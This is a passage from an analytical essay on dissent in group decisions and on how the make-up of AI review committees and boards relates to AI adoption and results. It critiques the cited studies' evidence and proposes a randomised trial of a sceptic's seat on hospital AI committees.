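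Groups fail partly because they negotiate over preferences before discussing the facts. When they do discuss facts, one that everybody knows is more likely to come up, because more people can mention it. Members also repeat facts that support what they already want, and examine unwelcome facts more critically than welcome ones. A fact that only one person knows seems less credible because nobody else can confirm it. A nurse who has seen an AI scribe leave out an allergy faces all these obstacles if her colleagues like the product.

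Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups find the best option. In some four-person groups, they gave two members facts that favoured one inferior option and the other two members facts that favoured another. Of these groups, 12 per cent found the best option, compared with 24 per cent of groups in which everyone's facts favoured the same inferior option. But this was a weak test, because people did not always prefer the option their facts favoured, and at most 15 of 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences.

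### Choosing an airline pilot

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem by asking people what they preferred before putting them into groups. Students played members of an airline's selection committee, which had to hire one of four pilots. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or having a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C was the best, but no member could see this alone:

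| | Candidate C | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| Facts that one member received | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

The students memorised their facts, named their preferred candidate and handed back their notes. The experimenters then formed groups of three that agreed or disagreed. They told each group that its members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly the best, and required a unanimous choice. After technical problems with some of the videotapes, 135 groups remained:

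| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 19 (100%) |

Disagreement also changed the discussion. Groups that disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed. They mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 54 per cent, and repeated each one about twice as often. Among the groups that agreed, one mentioned no facts and four never discussed candidate C. Groups that disagreed chose correctly about equally often whether one member opposed the other two (44 per cent) or all three wanted different candidates (43 per cent).

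Having a member who favours the right answer has a large and statistically strong benefit. However, the experimenters could not randomly assign students to favour candidate C, so those who did may have been better judges or more persuasive. The evidence that disagreement helps when every member is wrong is weaker. If just one more of the 28 agreeing groups had chosen correctly, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant (p would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.11). Disagreement of this kind also raised groups only to the level of chance, which is 25 per cent with four candidates.

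By a rough calculation, adding a dissenter chosen only for disagreeing might raise the share of groups that choose correctly from 7 per cent to about 31 per cent. In a pretest with the divided facts, 9 of 83 students preferred candidate C, the correct choice. Among those who would disagree with a majority for one of the wrong candidates, about 15 per cent would therefore favour C. The success rate was 62 per cent when the dissenter favoured C and 26 per cent when the dissenter favoured another wrong candidate, so the combined rate is 0.15 × 62 + 0.85 × 26, or about 31 per cent. More than two-thirds of groups would still choose wrongly.

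The extra discussion takes time. If disagreement lengthened a review board's meetings by the same proportion, four cases that now take two hours would take about three hours and 24 minutes.

### Hearing the facts and using them

A board cannot get the same benefit just by holding longer meetings. In a meta-analysis of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, summarised by the British Psychological Society, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch found that groups tended to make better decisions when they shared facts known to only one or a few members. But most groups spent most of their time on what everyone already knew, and groups that talked more shared fewer of the facts that only some members knew. In the pilot experiment, people who disagreed probably talked longer because they had something to settle.

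According to another summary of the meta-analysis, from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, the problem seemed particularly bad when groups sought a consensus rather than the answer to a problem that had one. Focused, highly structured discussions helped. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, similarly argue that a group has to get the intensity and bias right both in its discussion and in how its members process what they hear.

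Better incentives don't seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, and gave each characteristic of the candidates a rating so that members would agree on how much it counted. The groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

A much larger experiment distinguished between sharing facts and using them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups worked unaided, some saw a reminder to share information, and some had a human facilitator. Others had a facilitator based on GPT-4o, an AI language model, which posted a message every 90 seconds and often asked quiet members by name what they knew.

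The AI facilitator got people to share more information. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the groups that used it, compared with 39 per cent of unaided groups, and the aided groups covered about three more of the 30 facts on average. But they did not make better decisions. Of the aided groups, 23 per cent chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

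Alsobay and colleagues then calculated what each group would have chosen if it had added up the good and bad points its members mentioned. About 60 per cent of unaided groups and 63 per cent of those with the AI facilitator would have picked the best city. Many groups had therefore heard enough to choose correctly but still chose wrongly. Every member's own facts had favoured the same inferior city, and groups gave that city's score much more weight than the best city's. The facilitators were told to keep track of pros and cons, so a running list is probably not enough once people have formed a preference.

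In these experiments, all 19 groups whose members had all the facts from the start chose correctly, which may be the most useful result for an AI committee. The committee's secretary could ask each member, and some of the staff who have tried the tool, to write down what they know about it before members see a summary or give an opinion. Everyone would then read the same full set of notes. This would be easier than changing the membership, and it would help a committee of enthusiasts as well as a mixed one. It works only for facts that people recognise as relevant and are willing to write down.

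### Authentic dissent and the devil's advocate

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, describes two experiments that compare sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate. She also recounts how the Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and eliminated the traditional position in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who sincerely opposed her.

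In the first experiment, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low amount, and the messages that seemed to come from the other three were preprogrammed. In some groups, one of the supposed colleagues argued for a high amount, using the same arguments whether presented as sincere or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter. Participants who faced the sincere opponent thought about both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their own position.

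The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better-matched devil's advocate would do as well as authentic dissent. Groups discussed a management problem, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. The devil's advocate's real opinion was unknown in one version, known to be the opposite of what she argued in another, and known to match it in a third. None of these versions made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions, and authentic dissent did better than all three.

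The third version's failure is surprising because everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. The only difference between her and the authentic dissenter was that the experimenter had asked her to argue it. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they cannot change that person's mind. If so, a hospital could reduce a good sceptic's influence by announcing that she holds "the sceptic's seat". It would do better to appoint her as a clinician and let colleagues discover her doubts from what she says.

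These two experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not decisions. A longer list of solutions may not contain a better one, and participants read a script instead of arguing with a colleague who could respond. The results support preferring sincere critics but do not show how many bad decisions such critics prevent.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether groups look mainly for information that supports the option they already favour. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into groups of three whose members either favoured the same option or disagreed, and had some groups use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did, and members' confidence in their choice was an important part of the explanation. A review board may show the same bias when it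 chooses which hospitals to phone for references about an AI scribe.

Genuine disagreement and a devil's advocate may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied how groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation of commitment, which means continuing with a losing course of action or putting more into it, fell in groups whose members had disagreed from the start and that also used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role made criticism acceptable, while the real disagreement made it harder to dismiss. A deployer faces a similar choice when deciding whether to renew a disappointing AI contract on which it has already spent a lot. Stopping is not always right, however, because some projects recover.

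A devil's advocate may still be useful. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis favours assigned dissent over no dissent, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that such techniques raise the quality of group decisions. They point out that the benefit may come from the structure the technique gives a discussion. That would explain why Nemeth's experiments, in which participants only read scripted messages, found no such benefit.

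How a group organises assigned dissent also matters. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic has to offer a rival plan as well as objections. In 25 groups working on a complicated planning task, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. Groups whose members scored low on a measure of complex thinking did badly with devil's advocacy, making poorer recommendations and participating less equally.

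A rotating critic, which Marc Paradis proposed for hospital committees, is therefore a reasonable second choice when nobody on the board sincerely disagrees. The role should involve real work. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, describes investors who, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. The interviewee likens this to authentic dissent because the writer has to seriously consider that the choice is a mistake. The idea is plausible, but it comes from one company's practice, without a comparison group. Even so, a member with a week to prepare and access to the trial data will find more problems than one who is assigned the role at the start of a meeting.

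### Questions without a right answer

Some of an AI committee's decisions have no right answer, such as whether saving doctors' time justifies recording private conversations.

In *Group-level integrative complexity*, a study by Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021), groups of four students each wrote a joint statement on whether people who receive welfare benefits should have to work for the state. Trained coders rated each statement from 1 to 7. A statement scored 1 if it recognised only one point of view, 3 if it accepted several, and 5 if it also explained how they related and what trade-offs they involved.

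| Who wrote the statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Groups that agreed at the start | 2.33 |
| Groups that disagreed | 3.00 |
| Groups that disagreed and summarised step by step | 3.75 |
| Individuals working alone | 3.00 |

Disagreement led groups to acknowledge more than one view, but their statements were no more complex on average than those of people working alone. The third kind of group followed a set procedure. Two members who agreed began the discussion and summarised it after seven minutes. A third member, who held a different opinion, then joined and explained that opinion. After another discussion and summary, the fourth member joined. These groups began to connect the different views, but on average they did not reach the level the researchers had predicted.

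With only 12 groups of each kind, the exact differences are uncertain. A high score also means only that a statement deals with several considerations, and its conclusion may still be unwise. Still, the procedure is easy to copy. Two supporters of a scribe could discuss it and summarise their case before the privacy officer joined, followed by a sceptical nurse. The supporters would have to explain their reasoning to someone who had not heard it develop, and the later members would not have already spent 20 minutes agreeing with it.

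Studies of real work teams also suggest that disagreement helps only under the right conditions. De Dreu and West (2001) found that teams with dissenting minorities were more innovative when members took a large part in decisions. A dissenter who can speak but cannot influence decisions may add little, which is a further argument against token seats. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that such research relies on people's ratings of past events. Members of a successful team may remember more healthy debate than there was, and a correlation cannot show that dissent caused the innovation. Innovation is also a different goal from safety, since an innovative team can adopt things it should have refused.

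### What carries over to an AI committee

Facts probably go missing in AI committees the same way they do in these experiments. Committee members hold different facts because they do different jobs, and the vendor's presentation gives them all the same favourable ones, which is close to a hidden profile. But several other features of the experiments are quite unlike a committee's work.

Researchers designed these tasks so that members' first impressions would mislead them and the majority would start out wrong. A dissenter therefore had many chances to help and hardly any to do harm. A review board's first impression is often right, and a persuasive sceptic may then talk the board out of a useful tool. The experiments do not measure how often that happens. Whether the majority is right is especially important when the board can only approve or refuse. Anyone who disagrees with a wrong majority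 then favours the right answer, which is when dissent helped most in the pilot experiment, but anyone who disagrees with a right majority favours the wrong answer.

In the pilot experiment, the group had to agree unanimously, so the other two members could not outvote the dissenter. A board that decides by majority can do so after a few minutes of discussion. It can keep some of the benefit of a unanimity rule without adopting one, for instance by requiring members to discuss every written objection before they vote.

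In the other experiments, members had equal rank, but on a hospital committee a nurse may have to disagree with a medical director. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this imbalance with 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers assigned the roles at random and gave the junior a different preference from the seniors. The seniors would also decide together whether the junior received a bonus. About 80 per cent of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors wanted.

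Lee and colleagues also tested two ways for AI to help the junior. In one, an AI system posted its own counterarguments in the group's chat. In the other, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as if they were its own. The juniors rated their experience from 1 to 7:

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays objections |
|---|---|---|---|
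| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe. Seniors found it easy to ignore an objection that seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors watched this happen. When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors found the discussion more pleasant but felt no safer. A related study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), found that an AI devil's advocate made some juniors feel less alone, but the gain in psychological safety was not statistically significant.

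Each group in Lee and colleagues' experiment tried only one of the two AI methods, so these results come from few juniors, and the tasks had no right answers to check the decisions against. The findings still suggest caution about using anonymous suggestion boxes and similar devices on an AI committee, because an objection may need someone to answer questions about it. If a nurse is afraid to do this, a senior colleague who has checked her evidence could present the objection in his own name, with her agreement. The chair can also ask junior members to speak first, before they know what the director thinks.

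**Nobody's career was at stake in these experiments.** A manager who opposes the chief executive's favourite AI project may lose a promotion, a risk not faced by a student who annoys two strangers for half an hour. The bonus in Lee and colleagues' experiment only mildly imitated this risk, and everyone received the same pay in the end. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues stress that disagreement is worthless if people don't express it, and that members of real organisations often keep it to themselves. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate what a sceptic will contribute without protection from reprisal.

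**The groups met once.** Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that authentic dissent can make groups less cohesive and lead members to withdraw, which is a bigger problem for a standing committee than for three students in a single session. They also acknowledge that an organisation can hardly change a standing board's membership for every decision to ensure that somebody disagrees.

Other measures might partly replace disagreement. In experiments, groups solved hidden profiles (problems that require members to pool information each holds separately) more often when they had a norm of critical discussion. When the leader's own information was misleading, groups made better decisions under leaders who encouraged participation than under directive ones. A chair can encourage critical discussion and participation at every meeting, whoever the members are.

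A chair can also use the experimenters' method of finding out who disagrees. A few days before a meeting on a high-risk tool, each member sends the chair a provisional view and their main reason for it, without seeing anyone else's. If the views differ, the chair can make sure members discuss each reason before anybody proposes a compromise. If everyone agrees, the chair can invite a colleague from outside the board who is known to have doubts, or assign a member to write the case against the shared view.

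Even a lively argument can only bring out facts that at least one member knows. In the laboratory experiments, the members together always had enough information to find the best option. A hospital board may lack a crucial fact because nobody has tested for it. In that case, a sceptic's incentive to press for a trial matters more than her arguments.

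## Whether composition changes adoption and results

Laboratory experiments can show how a dissenter affects a decision that three students make in half an hour, but not whether an organisation with different people on its board or AI committee adopts more AI or gets more out of it. Researchers have to study that in real organisations, which choose their own board and committee members, often for reasons that also affect how well they use AI.

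### What would count as evidence

Suppose a hospital puts two data scientists on its AI committee, and its AI tools do well. Before crediting the data scientists, a researcher should check that they joined before the tools succeeded, since success makes recruiting easier. She should also compare the hospital with similar ones whose committees did not change, because the tools may have improved everywhere that year. Finally, she needs a measure of success that an outsider can check, such as the number of errors in a sample of notes, because people who approved a tool are likely to rate it generously in a survey.

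A comparison group can still mislead if the two groups differ in some other way. Suppose 70 per cent of hospitals belong to a larger health system. Of these, 80 per cent have an AI committee and 80 per cent test their AI for accuracy. Among independent hospitals, 30 per cent have a committee and 40 per cent test. Suppose also that committees have no effect on testing. The hospitals with a committee will still test more often (74 per cent, compared with 56 per cent of those without one), because system hospitals are more likely both to have a committee and to test.

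Comparing system hospitals only with each other would remove this gap, but researchers can adjust only for recorded differences. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every characteristic, including those nobody recorded.

### Directors' AI skills and company profits

The figures that advisers quote most often come from the Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) at MIT, which member companies fund. *Digitally Savvy Boards* (Woerner, 2025) describes how the centre's researchers searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US companies with revenue above $1 billion. They looked for 162 words, built from 31 basic terms such as "AI" and "technology ethics". They classed a board as "digitally and AI savvy" if the biographies of at least three directors indicated such skills, and 26 per cent of boards qualified.

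The companies with skilled boards had an average return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average. (Return on equity is a year's profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company.) The other companies averaged 3.8 points below. The second figure follows from the first, because if 26 per cent of companies are 10.9 points above average, the remaining 74 per cent must be about 10.9 × 26/74, or 3.8, points below it. So the shortfall is not separate evidence that a board without AI skills does harm.

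The study has a comparison group and measures profit, which is a better outcome than an executive's opinion. But the directors' biographies and the performance data come from the same period, the start of 2021 to the first quarter of 2024, so the study cannot show that the skilled directors joined before the profits were made. A rich, fast-growing company can attract directors whom others cannot. It may also have bought a lot of AI, which its directors can then mention in their biographies.

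Other evidence makes this explanation more plausible. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public companies with more accumulated research and development per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. This remained true after the researchers excluded technology companies and others that spend heavily on research. Companies with more accumulated research and development would probably adopt AI early whoever sat on their boards.

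Size is another problem, because large companies tend to have large boards, which have more chances to reach three skilled directors. The companies with skilled boards had market values averaging $15.5 billion above their industry's average, and Woerner acknowledges that they were probably larger. If every director had the same 18 per cent chance of having a qualifying biography, the binomial formula would give a board of ten about a 26 per cent chance of reaching three, which matches the study's figure. The chance would be 16 per cent for a board of eight and 37 per cent for a board of 12, even though the larger board's directors are no more skilled.

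AI also seems unlikely to have produced so large a gap so early. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of those companies had adopted AI in 2022, well into the period that the profit figures cover. The two studies define their terms differently, and CISR's word list includes other new technologies, but directors could hardly have raised profits through AI at companies that were not yet using it.

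The history of the word list raises a further doubt. CISR first did this analysis in 2019 and repeated it in 2024:

| Analysis | Words and phrases | Boards that qualified | Link with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 275 on digital technology | 24% | About 30% better on several measures |
| 2024, old list | The same 275 | 72% | None that was statistically significant |
| 2024, new list | 162, including newer kinds of AI | 26% | Return on equity 10.9 points above industry average |

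The researchers conclude that ordinary digital skills had become "table stakes", something every board needs but that no longer sets a company apart. If boards needed those skills, however, the 28 per cent without them should have done noticeably worse, and the analysis found no significant difference. Each list may instead have picked out whatever technology successful companies were talking about at the time. The researchers had a sensible reason to revise the list, since AI had changed a lot in five years. But because they revised it after the old one failed, the new list needs a test on later data. They could keep the 162 words fixed and see whether companies whose boards qualified in 2024 improve by 2028.

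The threshold of three directors has slightly better support. In 2019, companies with one or two skilled directors did no better than companies with none. One board chair told the researchers that a single such director changed little and two mostly talked to each other, but that with three, "digital became part of every board conversation". The researchers used the same threshold in 2024, so they did not choose it to fit the new data. The chair's account is plausible, but companies with three skilled directors also differ from those with one in size, wealth and interest in technology.

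Later accounts presented the correlation as causal. Weill, Woerner and Banner's *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance* reports in its abstract that these skills "gave their companies a significant performance edge". Axios called an AI-savvy board a major competitive advantage, and McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* uses the same numbers to introduce its advice to directors. MIT Sloan's headline, *Successful companies now have AI-savvy boards*, is closer to the evidence because it leaves open whether the success or the AI-savvy boards came first.

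The word search is also a very loose measure of expertise. In MSCI's study, Tufford and colleagues classed only about 2 per cent of directors as AI experts. Many directors who count towards CISR's threshold have probably worked near new technology without being able to question an AI project closely.

A better study could use the same sources to record each board's skills at the end of one year, then compare the company's profits over the next four years with those of companies similar in size, industry, research spending and earlier profits. It could also look at what happens when a skilled director leaves for an unrelated reason, such as reaching the board's retirement age. If performance then fell relative to similar companies, the case that directors' skills affect performance would be much stronger.

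### Boards that discuss AI at every meeting

Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026) surveyed 772 directors and senior executives around the world in the last quarter of 2025. Protiviti is a consulting firm that sells advice on AI, and its partner in the survey, BoardProspects, recruits directors. Respondents rated their organisation's return from AI and said how often its board discussed AI.

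| Return on AI, as the respondent saw it | Share of respondents | Board discusses AI at every meeting |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 63% |
| Moderate | 27% | 29% |
| Low or none yet | 55% | 13% |

This survey is weaker evidence than CISR's. The same person reported both the discussions of AI and the returns, and nobody checked the returns against accounts. A director who is enthusiastic about AI may remember more discussions of it and also judge the results more favourably. The survey measured both at the same time, so it cannot show whether the discussions came before the returns.

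The order could easily be the reverse, with the results coming before the board discussions. A board whose company has invested heavily in AI and is starting to see results has more to discuss than one whose company has a single small pilot. Protiviti reasons this way about another of its findings. Among respondents reporting high returns, 95 per cent were confident that their organisation could integrate AI into its operations, compared with 33 per cent of those reporting low returns. Protiviti presumes that the confidence came from earlier successes.

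Industry may explain some of the gap too. In technology, media and telecommunications, 55 per cent of boards discussed AI at every meeting, compared with 26 per cent overall. Companies in these industries might profit early from AI regardless of how often their boards discuss it.

Protiviti (2026) wrote in its announcement of the results that boards with AI as a standing agenda item are "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns". This correctly describes the correlation. Based on the figures in the table, about 43 per cent of respondents whose boards discussed AI at every meeting reported high returns, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. But a board could read the wording to mean that changing its agenda would improve returns, which the correlation does not show. Even among respondents whose boards discussed AI at every meeting, most did not report high returns.

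The survey also has little to do with composition, because it measures how often a board discusses AI, and any board can change that without replacing its members. Regular discussion is probably worthwhile for other reasons, since directors cannot oversee a subject they hear about only when managers choose to raise it.

### Academic studies of boards and executives

Academic researchers have used stronger methods, but often to answer a different question. Hudson and Morgan (2024), in *Industry Exposure to Artificial Intelligence, Board Network Heterogeneity, and Firm Idiosyncratic Risk*, followed more than 1,700 US companies for ten years. They looked at directors who also sit on other companies' boards and how varied those companies' industries were. The outcome they measured was idiosyncratic risk, the part of a company's share price movement that comes from the company or its industry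 rather than the whole market.

Companies whose directors had varied connections tended to have lower risk, and so did companies in industries where AI was important. But in the industries with the most AI, varied connections were associated with higher risk, unless the company operated in several lines of business. Hudson and Morgan suggest that investors become nervous when a company seems to be exploring a new technology and unfamiliar industries at the same time.

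The study follows companies for ten years, which is an advantage over a single survey. But it measures AI exposure by industry, so a company that uses no AI can still count as highly exposed. Share prices also reflect investors' beliefs about a company, which may have little to do with whether its board approved the right tools. Still, the finding weakens the idea that a more varied board is always better when AI is involved.

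*Artificial Intelligence and Board Gender Diversity as Complementary Drivers of Corporate Sustainability* (Chouchane, 2026) tests whether AI adoption and the share of women on the board affect companies' scores for environmental, social and governance performance. It covers 245 listed Saudi companies from 2015 to 2022 and uses a statistical method that tries to allow for causes running in both directions. It does not test whether women on the board change AI adoption.

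*AI Investment and Firm Productivity* (2025) comes closer to the question by relating the demographics of Japanese chief executives to their companies' use of AI. It records adoption only as yes or no, so a company with one chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. Only 7.3 per cent of the sample had a female chief executive, so any comparison between men and women depends on a small group. An executive's age or sex is also a poor guide to whether they doubt a particular tool.

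The effect of chief AI officers is hard to measure for the same reason as the effect of skilled directors. A company usually creates the post because it has already decided to expand its use of AI. If adoption then rises, that decision may explain both the appointment and the increase. A fairer comparison would be between companies that all decided to create the post but filled it at different times, perhaps because some candidates had longer notice periods.

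### Hospital committees and testing

In hospitals, testing AI tools for accuracy and bias is a better outcome to study than profit, because an AI committee directly controls it. Hospitals also answer detailed national surveys. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses responses from about half of US acute care hospitals. Predictive AI estimates the chance of an event, such as a patient's return to hospital within a month. Of the hospitals that used it in 2024, 66 per cent said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, and 74 per cent named more than one accountable person or group.

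For all or most of their predictive models, 71 per cent of the same hospitals reported checking accuracy, 57 per cent checking for bias and 58 per cent monitoring the models after introducing them. A year earlier, 63 per cent had reported checking accuracy and 44 per cent checking for bias. These figures do not show that hospitals with a committee test more, and nobody recorded who sat on the committees.

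Other differences between hospitals would complicate that comparison. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed 2,562 hospitals. After adjustment for other hospital characteristics, members of a health system were 26.8 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use machine learning or other predictive models in their patient records. Hospitals that bought their records software from a leading vendor were 20.6 points more likely than others to do so, and large hospitals were 15.2 points more likely than small ones. A single committee member would probably have a much smaller effect.

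Money affects testing as well as adoption. *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) covers an analysis of 2023 data by Paige Nong and colleagues. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes the analysis as one of the first national studies of the subject. Hospitals were more likely to test models on their own patients if they had high profit margins, belonged to a hospital system or had built the models themselves. A well-funded hospital can pay for both a committee and a data scientist, and the data scientist may be the reason testing gets done.

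In the most informative of these studies, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) asked whether hospitals that tested their predictive AI carefully were quicker to adopt generative AI, such as ambient scribes. They counted how many of three practices each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models: checking accuracy, checking for bias and monitoring after introduction.

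| Practices | Used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did all three were slower to adopt generative AI than hospitals that did only one, but about 80 per cent of each group either used it already or planned to within a year. Among these hospitals, after allowing for other characteristics, those with all three practices were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6). Hospitals that did no testing were the least likely to have any plans to use it.

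This fits the idea that careful review delays adoption by a year or so without preventing it, but there are other possible explanations. For example, a cautious chief executive might both insist on testing and prefer to let other hospitals go first. Everson and colleagues point to the records vendor as a strong influence, because a hospital can easily adopt its vendor's generative AI whether or not it has tested anything. The survey was conducted only once, and hospitals that plan to adopt within a year may not do so. The study also measures what hospitals do, not who decides, so it is better evidence for having a committee that demands tests than for including any particular member.

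Two hospitals that both report testing their AI may have done very different amounts of work, because "testing" can mean different things. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Among organisations that had bought AI from outside, 92 per cent said they evaluated it, but only 44 per cent of the leaders had a dedicated place to test it. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow ran properly, while others meant measuring accuracy, bias and safety over time.

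Whether a health system has a committee is no clearer a measure. A survey by CHIME and Censinet found that most US health systems had an AI steering committee. But Digital Medicine Society's *DiMe launches Operationalizing AI Governance in Healthcare* (2026) cites a survey of more than 230 health systems in which 82 per cent had little or no process for governing the AI they already used. It announces a sponsored project to fill that gap and does not name the survey. Both surveys could still be roughly right if many committees meet but have no settled way to review a tool.

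Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* covers a study in which researchers interviewed 17 people at 13 academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023. They found three kinds of governance, which *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* lists as well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. The centres' resources helped to determine which kind they had. The findings are useful for designing a larger study, but 13 centres are too few to show which kind leads to better decisions.

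Published frameworks also cannot settle whether an oversight body's composition changes adoption and results. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reports that 16 of 19 frameworks stress monitoring and maintenance. But framework writers read each other's work, so their agreement may reflect shared opinion more than independent evidence.

The grades below apply only to what each study can show about membership. Several are good studies of something else.

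| Study | Timing | Comparison | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISR (Woerner) | Skills and profits from the same period | Industry average | Return on equity | Weak |
| Protiviti | One survey | Respondents with lower returns | Respondent's opinion | Very weak |
| Hudson and Morgan | Ten years | Other companies over time | Share-price risk | Good design, indirect outcome |
| Chouchane | Eight years | Other companies over time | Sustainability score | Does not test AI adoption |
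| Chang and colleagues | Two yearly surveys | None between kinds of committee | Reported testing | Descriptive |
| Everson and colleagues | One survey | Hospitals with less testing, adjusted | Reported adoption | Moderate on testing, none on membership |

### A trial of the sceptic's seat

None of these studies isolates the effect of having a sceptic on an AI committee. They record directors' biographies, the frequency of discussion or the presence of a committee, but not which members doubted the tools under review. A randomised trial could isolate that effect, and hospitals would suit one because many of them review similar products.

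A trial would randomise committees. Each hospital would nominate two willing, qualified clinicians for one new voting seat, and a random draw would decide which of them takes it. Before the draw, both would rate the same ten anonymised proposals and write down what evidence would change their minds. One should be a sceptic who gives low ratings but names evidence that would persuade her, and the other should give ratings close to the committee's average.

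Both kinds of member would get the same paid hours, training, documents and voting rights. Each committee would have eight members, so the trial would compare the effect of adding a sceptic with that of adding an ordinary member. The researchers would tell the committee that they were studying membership, but not which kind of member it had received, because Nemeth's experiments suggest that people engage less with a critic they see as playing a part.

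The main outcome should be the number of wrong decisions rather than the number of approvals. If the trial counted only refusals, a sceptic who simply blocks proposals would look successful. Wrong decisions are hard to count with real proposals, because wrong rejections seldom come to light. The researchers could add test cases based on products whose performance other hospitals have already established, with identifying details changed. Members would agree in advance to review some test cases without being told which ones they were.

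Giving each committee 20 sound and 20 unsound test cases over two years would add fewer than two cases a month. These would hardly stand out at a large health system such as Inova Health in Virginia, which adds 12 or more AI features a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. At a small hospital that reviews two tools a month, the test cases would nearly double the work, and the researchers would have to pay for the members' time.

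The number of committees depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. In the earlier voting example, replacing an ordinary member with a sceptic cut wrong approvals from 16.3 to 11.0 per cent of unsound proposals under majority rule. The usual formula for comparing two percentages is:

cases per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. With p₁ = 0.163 and p₂ = 0.110, each group needs 654 unsound cases. But decisions by the same committee resemble each other, so 20 cases from one committee provide less information than 20 from different committees. If the correlation between them is 0.05, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many cases, or 1,275. At 20 cases per committee, that requires 64 committees with a sceptic and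 64 without. The same numbers would be enough to detect the matching rise in wrong rejections, from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent.

A trial with 128 committees is large but possible. The American Hospital Association surveys about 400 US health systems, so the researchers would probably need to include independent hospitals or hospitals in other countries. In May 2026, the Coalition for Health AI (2026) published governance guides, written with more than 100 healthcare organisations, that also prepare hospitals for a planned voluntary certification. Hospitals that are already rewriting their committees' charters could add a seat and fill it by lottery with little extra work, which may make the trial easier to run.

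The trial should cover two years of committee decisions, and the researchers should follow each approved real tool for a further 12 months. They would record its errors in a sample that outsiders check, how many staff still use it, how much time it saves and whether the hospital withdraws it. With a shorter follow-up, they could mistake a good tool for a bad one. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds signs of a "J-curve" at companies that build AI deeply into their work, where profitability falls before it rises. The researchers should also count the days each decision takes and the extra tests members request, since a sceptic may be useful mainly for requesting tests, such as one in a noisy clinic.

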